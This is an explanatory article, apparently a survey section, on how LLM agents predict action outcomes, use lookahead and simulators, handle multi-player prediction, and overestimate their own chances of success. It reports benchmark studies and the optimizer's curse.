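Hidden side effects are a larger problem in business software. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a database system with more than 4,000 automatic rules. In one example, an employee has the security clearance for two more pieces of equipment, so an agent assigns both. The first assignment triggers a hidden rule that lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three items. The employee is then no longer cleared for the second item, but the agent sees only that both assignments succeeded.

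The researchers asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to list every database change that a series of actions would cause. They then measured the overlap between the predicted and real changes, which is the number of changes on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for the other two. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed far too few changes. The scoring was strict, and writing "0" instead of "False" counted as an error. The models also couldn't have worked out all the hidden rules from general knowledge.

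Missing information explains only part of the problem. Agents completed 2% to 8% of tasks without breaking a constraint when they saw only the system's ordinary responses, and 14% to 30% when they also saw a log of every change after each action. Even with the log, they lost track of the current state and failed to connect an early change to a later violation. Stronger models released since then may be better at this, but they would still need a way to find out what the hidden rules do.

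Models have also been poor at recognizing when no plan can work. In the test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the older models recognized an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those came from a single task. They wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they treated nearly every task as solvable. None of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested identified the impossible tasks, despite instructions to report such cases.

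It is unclear how much the best planners have improved at recognizing impossible tasks, because Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for valid plans. Showing that no plan exists can be harder than finding one, since it means ruling out every possible sequence of actions. But some of the impossible tasks needed much less reasoning. In one, a model only had to notice that the destination city had no truck.

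## Does imagining outcomes help an agent choose?

Imagining the outcome of each possible action can help an agent complete a task, but the benefit doesn't always come from accurate predictions. In a controlled experiment from November 2026, models' own predictions didn't improve their individual choices, although the true outcomes did. Over whole tasks, one model's predictions helped about as much as the true outcomes, even though most of the objects it predicted it would find weren't there. Its predictions seem to have helped mainly by bringing up information it already had.

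### Lookahead step by step

An agent that uses lookahead repeats four steps:

1. Propose several candidate actions.
2. Predict in writing what it would observe after each one. This is self-simulation if the agent's own model makes the prediction.
3. Score each candidate, with its prediction, for how much it would help with the task.
4. Execute the candidate with the highest score, read the real result and start again.

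The agent proposes candidate actions, predicts the outcome n(a) of each candidate a, and executes the one with the highest score(h, a, n(a)), where h is the history so far. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls this pattern propose–simulate–score and describes several web agents that use it. Choosing the highest score tends to favour candidates that the scorer has overrated.

The standard example is WebDreamer, from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It is designed for websites, where an agent often can't undo an action such as placing an order. GPT-4o proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. On a shopping site, it might consider clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box. GPT-4o then describes how each action would change the page and rates the result 1 if the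 task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if it would have gone wrong. WebDreamer repeats this simulation several times and averages each action's ratings. "Electronics" has the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of real websites, GPT-4o completed 26.0% when it acted without lookahead and 37.0% when it used WebDreamer to look ahead. A difference of 11 tasks could partly be luck, but success also rose from 17.6% to 23.6% on a second benchmark and from 20.2% to 25.0% on a third. WebDreamer took two to three times as long per task as acting directly. GPT-4o is several generations old, so the size of these gains may not carry over to current models.

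WebDreamer's advantage shrank when it imagined two or three steps ahead instead of one. GPT-4o tended to imagine useful next actions even when they weren't available on the page it had just predicted. Every candidate action then seemed to lead somewhere promising, so the scores no longer separated good candidates from bad.

### Why removing the simulation is a weak control

To test whether the simulations mattered, Gu and colleagues removed them and had GPT-4o score the actions alone. This worked only slightly better than acting without lookahead, and much worse than the full method. They concluded that simulation plays a crucial role.

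But removing a simulation takes away the prediction and also some extra text, a description of the candidate, and a reminder of how the candidate relates to the task. Any of the last three could have improved the scorer's choice, even if the prediction was wrong.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, found a case where this comparison would have been misleading. They had Gemma 4 31B compare four candidate actions side by side in ALFWorld, the household text game. It chose the best action 63.6% of the time without simulations, 69.2% with its own simulations, and 70.3% when they replaced each simulation with a meaningless sentence of the same length. The gain of 5.6 percentage points with simulations therefore doesn't show that prediction helped.

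An earlier study found a gap between true outcomes and a model's own predictions. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick the right action from ten candidates on a website. GPT-4o was right 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the real page each action would lead to.

In a separate test on 200 web tasks, the researchers compared sources of predictions for an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The agent completed 18.0% of the tasks without predictions and 17.5% with predictions from GPT-4o mini itself, a difference of one task. Predictions from a small Llama model trained on records of these websites raised success to 22.0%. The trained model could supply knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked. However, when the researchers examined 50 of its wrong predictions, 42% included things that shouldn't have been there, such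 as products the shop didn't sell.

### Testing lookahead with placebo notes

Chen and Chen's main experiment kept the lookahead procedure fixed and changed only the note beside each candidate action. It used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, where an agent moves around a house to find, heat, clean or put away objects. The four candidates for each decision were an action chosen by a planning program, two other possible actions, and one that couldn't take effect in the current state.

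The planning program had the location of every object, so it could calculate the fewest steps needed to finish the task after each candidate. A choice was correct if no other candidate led to a shorter plan. Choosing at random would be right about 26% of the time.

The experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model wrote its own simulations and scored the candidates from 1 to 9. A candidate's final score was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a candidate would score 7.5 if the model split its probability equally between 7 and 8.

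Some notes were placebos, which kept one feature of a simulation but not its prediction. One was generic text of the same length, and another described the action's purpose. Chen and Chen also swapped simulations between candidate actions, so that each note described the outcome of a different action. For comparison, they ran the game to get the true observation after every candidate action. They also made altered versions of these observations, including one that reversed whether the action worked and one that hid the objects it revealed.

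The top row of the table gives accuracy without notes, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Note beside each candidate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic text | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Self-simulations, swapped | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
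| True observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True observation, objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True observation, success reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True observations, swapped | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |

True observations raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. Swapped and reversed notes made the models' choices much worse, which shows that they used the information in the notes, but their own simulations contained little that improved the choice.

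The gain from true observations overstates what a better world model could achieve, because a true observation can reveal what is inside a closed drawer, which no model could reliably predict from the history. When the note leaves out newly revealed objects, it still shows whether the action works and how it changes the state. This is closer to what perfect knowledge of the game's rules would provide, and it improved the two larger models' results by only about 2.5 points.

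### How a useless action came out on top

One of Llama's decisions shows how a simulation can make a choice worse. The agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It is standing at a garbage can and has just seen the CD there, so the best action is to take the CD. Without notes, Llama gives this action the highest score, 7.34.

Another candidate is to go to the garbage can, where the agent already is. Llama scores this useless move 6.82 without a note. Its simulation then describes the agent arriving at the garbage can and seeing the CD. With this note, the score rises to 7.47, above the score for taking the CD. The real game would return "Nothing happens." When Llama is given that observation instead, the score falls to 5.04.

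The simulation is right about the CD but wrong about whether the agent can carry out the action. Llama simulated 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked, including every move to the agent's current location. Qwen made this mistake for 25% of impossible actions and Gemma for 27%.

Simulating executability correctly also predicted a right choice better than simulating any other part correctly. When Llama correctly simulated which of the four actions could take effect, its accuracy was 10.7 points higher than without notes. For all three models, simulation with even one mistake about executability was harmful on average. Correctly predicting which objects would appear mattered much less, and all three models were poor at it.

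Qwen and Gemma predicted whether an action was possible much better than Llama did, but the scores they gave to actions already reflected that knowledge. Without notes, Qwen chose an impossible action in only 3.7% of decisions and Gemma in 2.6%. Their simulations identified more than 80% of the impossible actions they had already ranked last, but only about 62% of the others, where a warning could have changed the choice.

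A model writes a self-simulation using the same history and training it uses to score the action, so the simulation can't add new evidence about the environment. Simulating can still help if the model works out a consequence it would otherwise miss when scoring, but this didn't happen often enough here to raise accuracy.

Simulations from a better-informed source did help. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it used Qwen's simulations. Llama's simulations lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5. Correcting only the mistakes about whether an action could be executed in each model's own simulations raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama, 2.1 for Qwen and 2.3 for Gemma.

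Chen and Chen also asked each model to check an action's preconditions before simulating it. Llama then predicted success for 32% of impossible actions, down from 86%, but it also predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked. Its accuracy was about the same as without notes. Qwen's accuracy rose by 1.3 points, and Gemma's didn't improve. The check didn't give the models a reliable way to tell possible actions from impossible ones.

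### Why simulations helped over whole games

The results were different when the agents played whole games. Chen and Chen had Qwen and Gemma play 134 games of up to 40 steps, proposing their own candidate actions at each step. The table shows the percentage of games each model completed and, for Qwen, how many of its moves were to places it had already visited.

| Method | Qwen: games completed | Qwen: repeat visits | Gemma: games completed |
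|---|---|---|---|
| Act without scoring candidates | 74.6 | 51 | 77.6 |
| Score candidates without notes | 81.3 | 39 | 70.9 |
| Purpose of the action | 86.6 | 31 | 73.9 |
| Recalled observation | 87.3 | 29 | 72.4 |
| Self-simulation | 90.3 | 32 | 76.9 |
| Self-simulations, swapped | 76.1 | 40 | not tested |
| True observation | 88.8 | 35 | 77.6 |

Self-simulation raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3% (109 games) to 90.3% (121 games). Qwen did no better with true observations, succeeding in 119 games. Yet when Qwen went somewhere new because it had imagined the target object there, the object was there only 32% of the time.

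This is partly because even unreliable beliefs can guide a search. Without notes, Qwen found the target on 16% of its first visits to a place, so the locations it imagined were right about twice as often as its usual choices. A person looking for a watch would also try a dresser before a row of shelves, without being sure the watch was there.

Simulations also restated what Qwen had found in earlier searches. After many steps, the result of an earlier search is somewhere in a long record, and the name of a candidate action doesn't include it. If Qwen simulates going back to an empty shelf, the simulation often repeats what Qwen saw there, so the scorer gets that information along with the candidate.

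Chen and Chen tested the value of such reminders by using notes that contained no predictions. For an action such as going to a shelf, the note repeated the agent's last observation there or stated that the agent hadn't been there yet. Qwen completed 109 games without notes, 117 with these notes, and 121 with self-simulation. The notes without predictions therefore produced two thirds of the improvement that self-simulation did.

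One game shows both effects. Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it visited twelve shelves in order, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same shelves again and never finished. With self-simulation, it imagined watches on an armchair and a dresser. It found no watch on the armchair and never tried the dresser, where there was one. But it kept searching new places, found a watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps.

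Reminders could help less in the test of single decisions, because half of those decisions came in the first three steps, when there was little history to search. The planning program also had the location of every object. If the watch is in a drawer, looking in an unopened cabinet and returning to an empty shelf can both count as wrong choices. In a real search, opening the cabinet rules it out, so avoiding places it has already checked can help an agent win games without much improving its accuracy on single decisions.

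The reminder explanation is well supported for Qwen but not for Gemma. Recalled observations added only 1.5 points to Gemma's success rate, which could be chance. Scoring candidates without notes made Gemma do worse than acting without lookahead. Adding self-simulation raised its success rate by 6.0 points, but that only brought it back to about the level it had without lookahead.

Even for Qwen, "two thirds" is a rough estimate, because recalled observations and self-simulation were only four games apart and each method had only one run. The prompts also included no more than the last ten steps. In a long game, a recalled observation may therefore have supplied information that the scorer's prompt otherwise left out, rather than just a reminder of what was already there.

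### How far the results apply

ALFWorld is a single text game with fixed rules, and websites are much less predictable. The study tested only one step of lookahead and used one set of instructions for each role. Every decision in the first test included exactly one impossible action, so knowing whether an action could be executed mattered more than it would for an agent that rarely proposes impossible ones. The results show that WebDreamer's comparison with bare actions can't rule out reminders as the source of its gains, but they don't show that reminders were the source.

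The three models were also small, and much stronger ones were available at the time. Qwen ran without its reasoning mode, and every scorer had to answer with a single digit. A reasoning model could recall earlier observations and check preconditions before choosing, so separate simulations might add less. But it might also write better simulations, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

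Some evidence suggests that stronger agents gain less from lookahead. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of adding predictions in four settings (two kinds of agent, each in ALFWorld and a science game). With GPT-5.4 mini, agents did worse with predictions than without them in 13 of the 16 combinations. The best method, which keeps a memory of real outcomes and hides predictions in which the model has low confidence, improved success in two settings and lowered it in the other two, but all four differences could be due to chance. The same method raised the weaker Gemma 4 26B's success in all four settings, by 1.5 to 7.8 points.

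The study also found that much worse predictions don't necessarily lead to much worse decisions. In the science game, clearing the memory before each new sequence of actions cut the share of Gemma's predictions that were exactly correct from 51.6% to 20.7%. Clearing it before each task lowered the agent's success rate by only 1.1 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect, because the agent had five attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. But a wrong prediction does no harm if the agent would have taken the same action anyway, and the agent can often recover once it sees the real result.

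### When the agent can use a perfect simulator

If inaccurate predictions were the only problem, giving agents a perfect simulator should solve it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* with nine models that can process images. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, navigating a building, controlling a robot arm and pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator was an exact copy of the task's environment, so an agent could try an action there and see its real effect without affecting the task itself.

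The agents attempted the tasks without the simulator, with the simulator as an optional tool, and with instructions to simulate every action before taking it. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed and how often they used the simulator at least once when it was optional.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Tasks with optional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
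| GPT-5 mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7 |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did better with the optional simulator, and only by one or two points. Six of the other models did worse and one didn't change. GPT-5's gain came mainly from the frozen lake and box games. Its success rate on the lake rose from 77% to 89%, although it used the simulator in only a fifth of those games.

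Five of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 30% of tasks. They used it even less for questions about images, where a video generator replaced the exact copy. GPT-5 never used it for those questions, and accuracy hardly changed for any model.

Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell by 8 points. Across the models, attempts with more simulations were less likely to succeed. Hard tasks may partly explain this, because an agent that is stuck has more reason to simulate. But Qian and colleagues also found agents repeating the same actions, planning again and again without making progress, and misreading what the simulator showed. GPT-4o classified most of these failures, and its labels for the main cause matched those of human reviewers in about 82% of the 60 cases they checked.

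The turn limit is a simpler explanation for the results when simulation was required. Agents had 15 turns per task, and each simulation used one. When GPT-4o mini had to simulate, it averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns. That left it about two turns to act, so it's unsurprising that it completed only 4% of tasks. Optional simulations also used up turns, which may account for some of the smaller losses. A fairer test would count only real actions toward the limit.

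Even setting aside turn limits, this task is harder than the one in Chen and Chen's experiment, where the software gave the model an accurate note for every candidate. The agent had to decide whether to simulate and which action to try, then remember that the result wasn't real. Qian and colleagues report that agents often used simulation to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. Lookahead avoids that problem by simulating every candidate, but it still needs a rule for when simulation is worthwhile.

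The study ran each test once and didn't include Claude or Gemini models. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, so the results don't show how well the best agents of late 2026 would use a simulator.

### Training for better choices

One way to improve lookahead is to train the world model to make predictions that help the agent choose between actions. Even an accurate prediction can fail to do this. For example, if two buttons lead to pages with the same menu, a correct description of the menu doesn't help the scorer rank one button above the other.

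*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes training a world model to capture the differences between the results of different actions. The world model predicts the result of an action, and a judge model is given the prediction and two real pages, one produced by that action and the other by a different action from the same starting point. The world model is rewarded if the judge matches the prediction to the right page. The paper reports that this improved both the ranking of candidate actions and the success of web agents, compared with training a world model to reproduce the next page or a fixed summary of it.

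The agent can also learn when to simulate. *WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5-VL models to operate Android phones and let them call a world model while reasoning. Successful attempts earned a larger reward if they used fewer simulations than other attempts at the same task. Among failed attempts, those with fewer simulations received a larger penalty.

On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the untrained 7B model completed 22.4% of tasks on its own and 28.7% with ordinary lookahead using the same world model. After training, it completed 39.8%. Some of that improvement probably came from practising phone tasks, since a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning without a world model completed 30.8%. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the 9-point gap between them doesn't measure how much better the agent became at using simulations.

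## Why do agents expect to succeed more often than they do?

Agents overestimate their chances of success partly because a long plan needs many predictions to all be right, and partly because picking the best-looking option favours options the agent has overrated. They also lower their forecasts too little when a task is hard. In a study from early 2026, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73% for the chance that it had fixed a software problem, but it had fixed only 35% of the problems. Most newer models researchers have tested still overrate themselves, though Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its work on a test where it did very well.

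### How errors add up over a long plan

Suppose an agent plans ten steps and predicts the result of each with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten predictions are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty steps, it is 36%. To be right about all ten steps 95% of the time, the agent would need 99.5% accuracy on each one.

This makes an agent overconfident only if it ignores how the probabilities multiply. An agent that multiplied them would correctly forecast 60%. The agent expects too much if it checks each step, finds that each will probably work, and concludes that the whole plan will probably work.

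Real errors may not be independent. If they mostly come from one misunderstanding, such as being wrong about which server a command will run on, they cluster in a few plans, and more than 60% of plans contain no error. In a rollout, where the model builds each prediction on its earlier ones, the first error also makes the later predictions unreliable, because they start from a state that doesn't exist. This doesn't change the 60%, but the results of the other plans can be far from what the model predicted. An agent that reads the real result after every step can often adjust its plan, so its chance of success may be much higher than its chance of predicting every step correctly.

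The errors that remain in a finished plan also tend to be optimistic. An agent usually drops a step that it wrongly expects to fail and never finds out that it would have worked, while the steps that it wrongly expects to succeed stay in the plan.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent also tends to overestimate its results when it compares several options and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the agent's estimate of each option is right on average.

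Suppose every option is worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by a random amount from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate, which it has probably overrated.

| Number of options | Average estimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a version of it. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best. The estimate of a is at least as high as the estimate of b, so

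estimate(a) − value(a) ≥ [estimate(b) − value(b)] + [value(b) − value(a)]

The first bracket averages zero because the estimates are right on average. The second bracket is the agent's regret, or how much worse its choice is than the best one available. So, on average, the agent overrates its choice by at least its average regret.

The overestimate can also be much larger than the regret. With ten options each worth 0, the agent overrates its choice by 1.54, but its regret is zero because every option is equally good. The optimism still does harm if the agent then uses the estimate to decide whether to act at all, or whether to ask a person first.

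The effect shrinks as the differences between the options grow. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.07. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case, which made the effect look less persistent than it is.

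Picking the option with the highest estimate leads an agent to overrate its choice only when the errors differ between options. Suppose two options have the same value and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and an agent that picks the higher estimate overrates its choice by 0.5 on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero. An agent that misjudges its disk space may therefore be wrong about all its options without being biased towards any of them.

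Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of options vary as much as the errors do, the agent should move each estimate halfway towards the options' average value. This can change which option ranks first when some estimates are less reliable than others. As Ben-Haim points out, the difficulty is knowing how much the true values and the errors vary. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes that the overrated candidates are typically ones that the training data doesn't cover, where a model also has the least basis for judging its own errors.

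### When other people affect the outcome

Predictions are harder when the outcome also depends on other people's decisions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in two such settings. One was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Each round, the players write their orders in secret, then carry them out simultaneously. The other was Polymarket, where people bet on future events by trading shares priced between 0 and 1. The price of a share serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

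The tests used records of real Polymarket trades and of Diplomacy games that people had played without negotiating. In Diplomacy, a model had to predict the next board, and its answer counted as correct only if every piece and supply centre was right. In Polymarket, it had to predict whether the price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Each test had two versions, in which the model saw either everyone's upcoming orders or trades, or only those of the one player or trader it was meant to help.

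The study prompted GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, both at low reasoning effort, and trained two small Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from each setting. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Diplomacy, all orders | Diplomacy, own orders | Polymarket, all trades | Polymarket, own trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.1 | 6.7 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.5 | 7.5 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
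| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 59.7 | 20.1 | 66.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 65.1 | 20.8 | 65.5 | 60.2 |

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 20.8% when it didn't have the other players' orders. In movement rounds, where pieces can block and attack each other, it fell from 30.8% to 1.8%. On those rounds, a simple rule that carried out the agent's orders and kept everyone else's pieces in place scored 1.9%.

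Training on more examples helped much more when the model was given every player's orders. With 320,000 examples, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted 93.8% of boards from everyone's orders, but only 24.4% from the agent's orders alone. The model had learned the rules of the game without learning what the other players would do. Having it predict their orders first raised its original score only from 20.8% to 22.9%. In games with negotiation, showing Qwen3-1.7B the messages the agent had sent and received didn't improve its predictions of the board.

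The drop was smaller in Polymarket, partly because the agent's own trade could be large enough to drive the price. Knowing everyone else's trades raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about one percentage point when the agent placed a large order, and by about 22 points when it didn't trade.

Nobody can reliably predict the secret orders of six opponents, so a score of 20.8% doesn't necessarily mean the agent reasoned poorly. Low accuracy becomes a problem when an agent assumes that the one board it predicted is what will happen.

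### Predicting several rounds, and orders nobody gave

Ni and colleagues also had the models predict five Diplomacy rounds in a row, starting each round from the board they had just predicted. Given everyone's orders, Qwen3-8B got the fifth board exactly right 13.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% when it started the fifth round from the real board. This is roughly what compounding errors would produce, since five independent predictions, each 65.1% likely to be right, would all be right 11.7% of the time. Given only the agent's orders, no model got any fifth board exactly right. On a score that gives credit for each correctly placed piece, GPT-6 Sol fell from 86.6 to 53.9 out of 100 when it built on its own predictions.

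An agent comparing two actions also has to predict the result of the one it doesn't take. Records alone aren't enough to check that prediction, so the researchers used a program that applies the rules of Diplomacy. They changed the agent's orders in recorded rounds, kept everyone else's the same, and calculated the new board. Sometimes the change made no difference, as can happen when an opponent blocks both the old move and the new one.

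The table shows how often each model wrongly predicted a different board in those cases.

| Model | Own orders only | Everyone's orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 51.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59.6% | 29.4% |

Given only the agent's orders, the trained Qwen models predicted an effect in more than half of the cases where there was none. Ni and colleagues suggest that the models assumed different orders for the other players in their two predictions. Since everyone writes orders in secret, changing the agent's orders can't change anyone else's in the same round. A fair comparison therefore has to keep the other players' orders fixed, just as we had to keep the state of the disk fixed in the question about the failed build. Otherwise, an agent may prefer an action only because it assumed weaker opposition to it.

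The same explanation can't account for the GPT-6 models, which made this mistake more often when they had everyone's orders. Some of their errors were random variation. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, GPT-6 Sol predicted the same changes every time in only 3 of 17 cases, so its two predictions could differ even when the orders were the same.

### Plans that worked only in the simulation

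To test whole plans, Ni and colleagues used DipNet, an older program that imitates human Diplomacy players. DipNet played as the agent and as its six opponents. A game counted as a success if the agent had at least as many supply centres after ten rounds as at the start. The agent succeeded in 65.0% of real games.

The researchers then had DipNet play as the agent in games simulated by each language model. The model received only the agent's orders and predicted each new board, so it also had to predict what the opponents did. Finally, the researchers replayed the agent's orders from these simulated games in the real game.

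| Model | Success in the imagined game | Success with the same orders in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82.8% | 42.2% |

With GPT-6 Sol and both Qwen models, the same player succeeded much more often in imagined games than in real ones. The optimizer's curse can't explain this, because DipNet didn't use the predictions to choose between plans. The opponents in the imagined games seem to have resisted less than the real DipNet did. When Qwen3-1.7B also received the opponents' orders, success in its imagined games fell to 55.8%, compared with 50.8% in the replayed games.

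The replays make the plans look somewhat worse than they were, because the opponents could respond to the real board while the agent had to keep following its old orders even after the game had taken a different course. An agent that planned in a simulation and then watched what happened could revise its plan.

In another experiment, the agent did use predictions, choosing among several sets of orders by lookahead in each round of movement. The predictions came from Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 320,000 examples. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the model predicted larger gains for the agent's pick, but the real gains didn't grow. The optimizer's curse produces this pattern when predictions are too poor to tell good options from bad ones.

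More candidates did help when the model received the opponents' orders. With ten candidates, the agent then gained nearly as many supply centres as it did with an exact simulator. So considering more options can help, but only as far as the predictions distinguish better options from worse ones.

### Learning from imagined games

Simulations that are too optimistic for planning can still be useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to copy the agent's orders from successful games, then tested it in 200 real games against DipNet.

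| Games used for training | Success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |

Adding 1,000 imagined games to 1,000 real ones helped about as much as adding another 1,000 real games. With 200 test games, differences of a few points could be chance, but training on only imagined games did seem to be worse than training on the same number of real ones. A model that first learned to predict boards from 320,000 examples and then trained on 1,000 real games succeeded 59.5% of the time, close to DipNet's 61.0%.

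The imagined games probably worked because DipNet still chose the agent's orders in them. The new model learned sensible responses to plausible boards, so it mattered less whether those boards would actually have occurred.

These results come from one game against opponents who always play the same way on the same board. People adapt, so they may be even harder to predict. The GPT-6 models might have done better with more reasoning, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

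### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent can also state its chance of success without simulating anything. This is different from predicting its own actions, because an agent may know exactly what it will do and still be wrong about whether those actions will work.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. This second agent could read files but couldn't run code.

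The second agent made its estimates at different stages. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, either with ordinary instructions or with instructions to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
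|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All the estimates were too high except Claude's estimate late in the attempt, which was too low. Confidence fell as the attempts went on, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. It rose again once the change was finished.

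In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not be able to find the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After seeing the finished code, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed. Code that looks right can reassure a reviewer even when the original doubt, in this case about the setting's name, hasn't been resolved.

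The way agents revise their code may add to this effect. If an agent keeps revising until it can see nothing wrong, the remaining flaws are ones it is bad at noticing, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss them too. Kaddour and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they did check whether models favour their own work on 25 tasks and found no consistent pattern. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's 91%.

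### What asking for bugs improved

An agent has poor calibration if its stated probabilities of success don't match how often it succeeds, and poor discrimination if it doesn't give higher probabilities to the tasks it completes than to the tasks it fails. An agent that gives every task a 35% chance of success and succeeds 35% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which results to check.

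Asking for bugs improved calibration for all three models but had mixed effects on discrimination. The study measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
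| After, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The request lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 percentage points for successful attempts and 12 points for failed ones. Because the two drops were nearly equal, the estimates became no better at distinguishing failures from successes. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's ordinary estimates would give the same benefit.

For the other two models, estimates fell more for failures than for successes, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a failed one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after tracing the new field and finding that a later function would leave it out.

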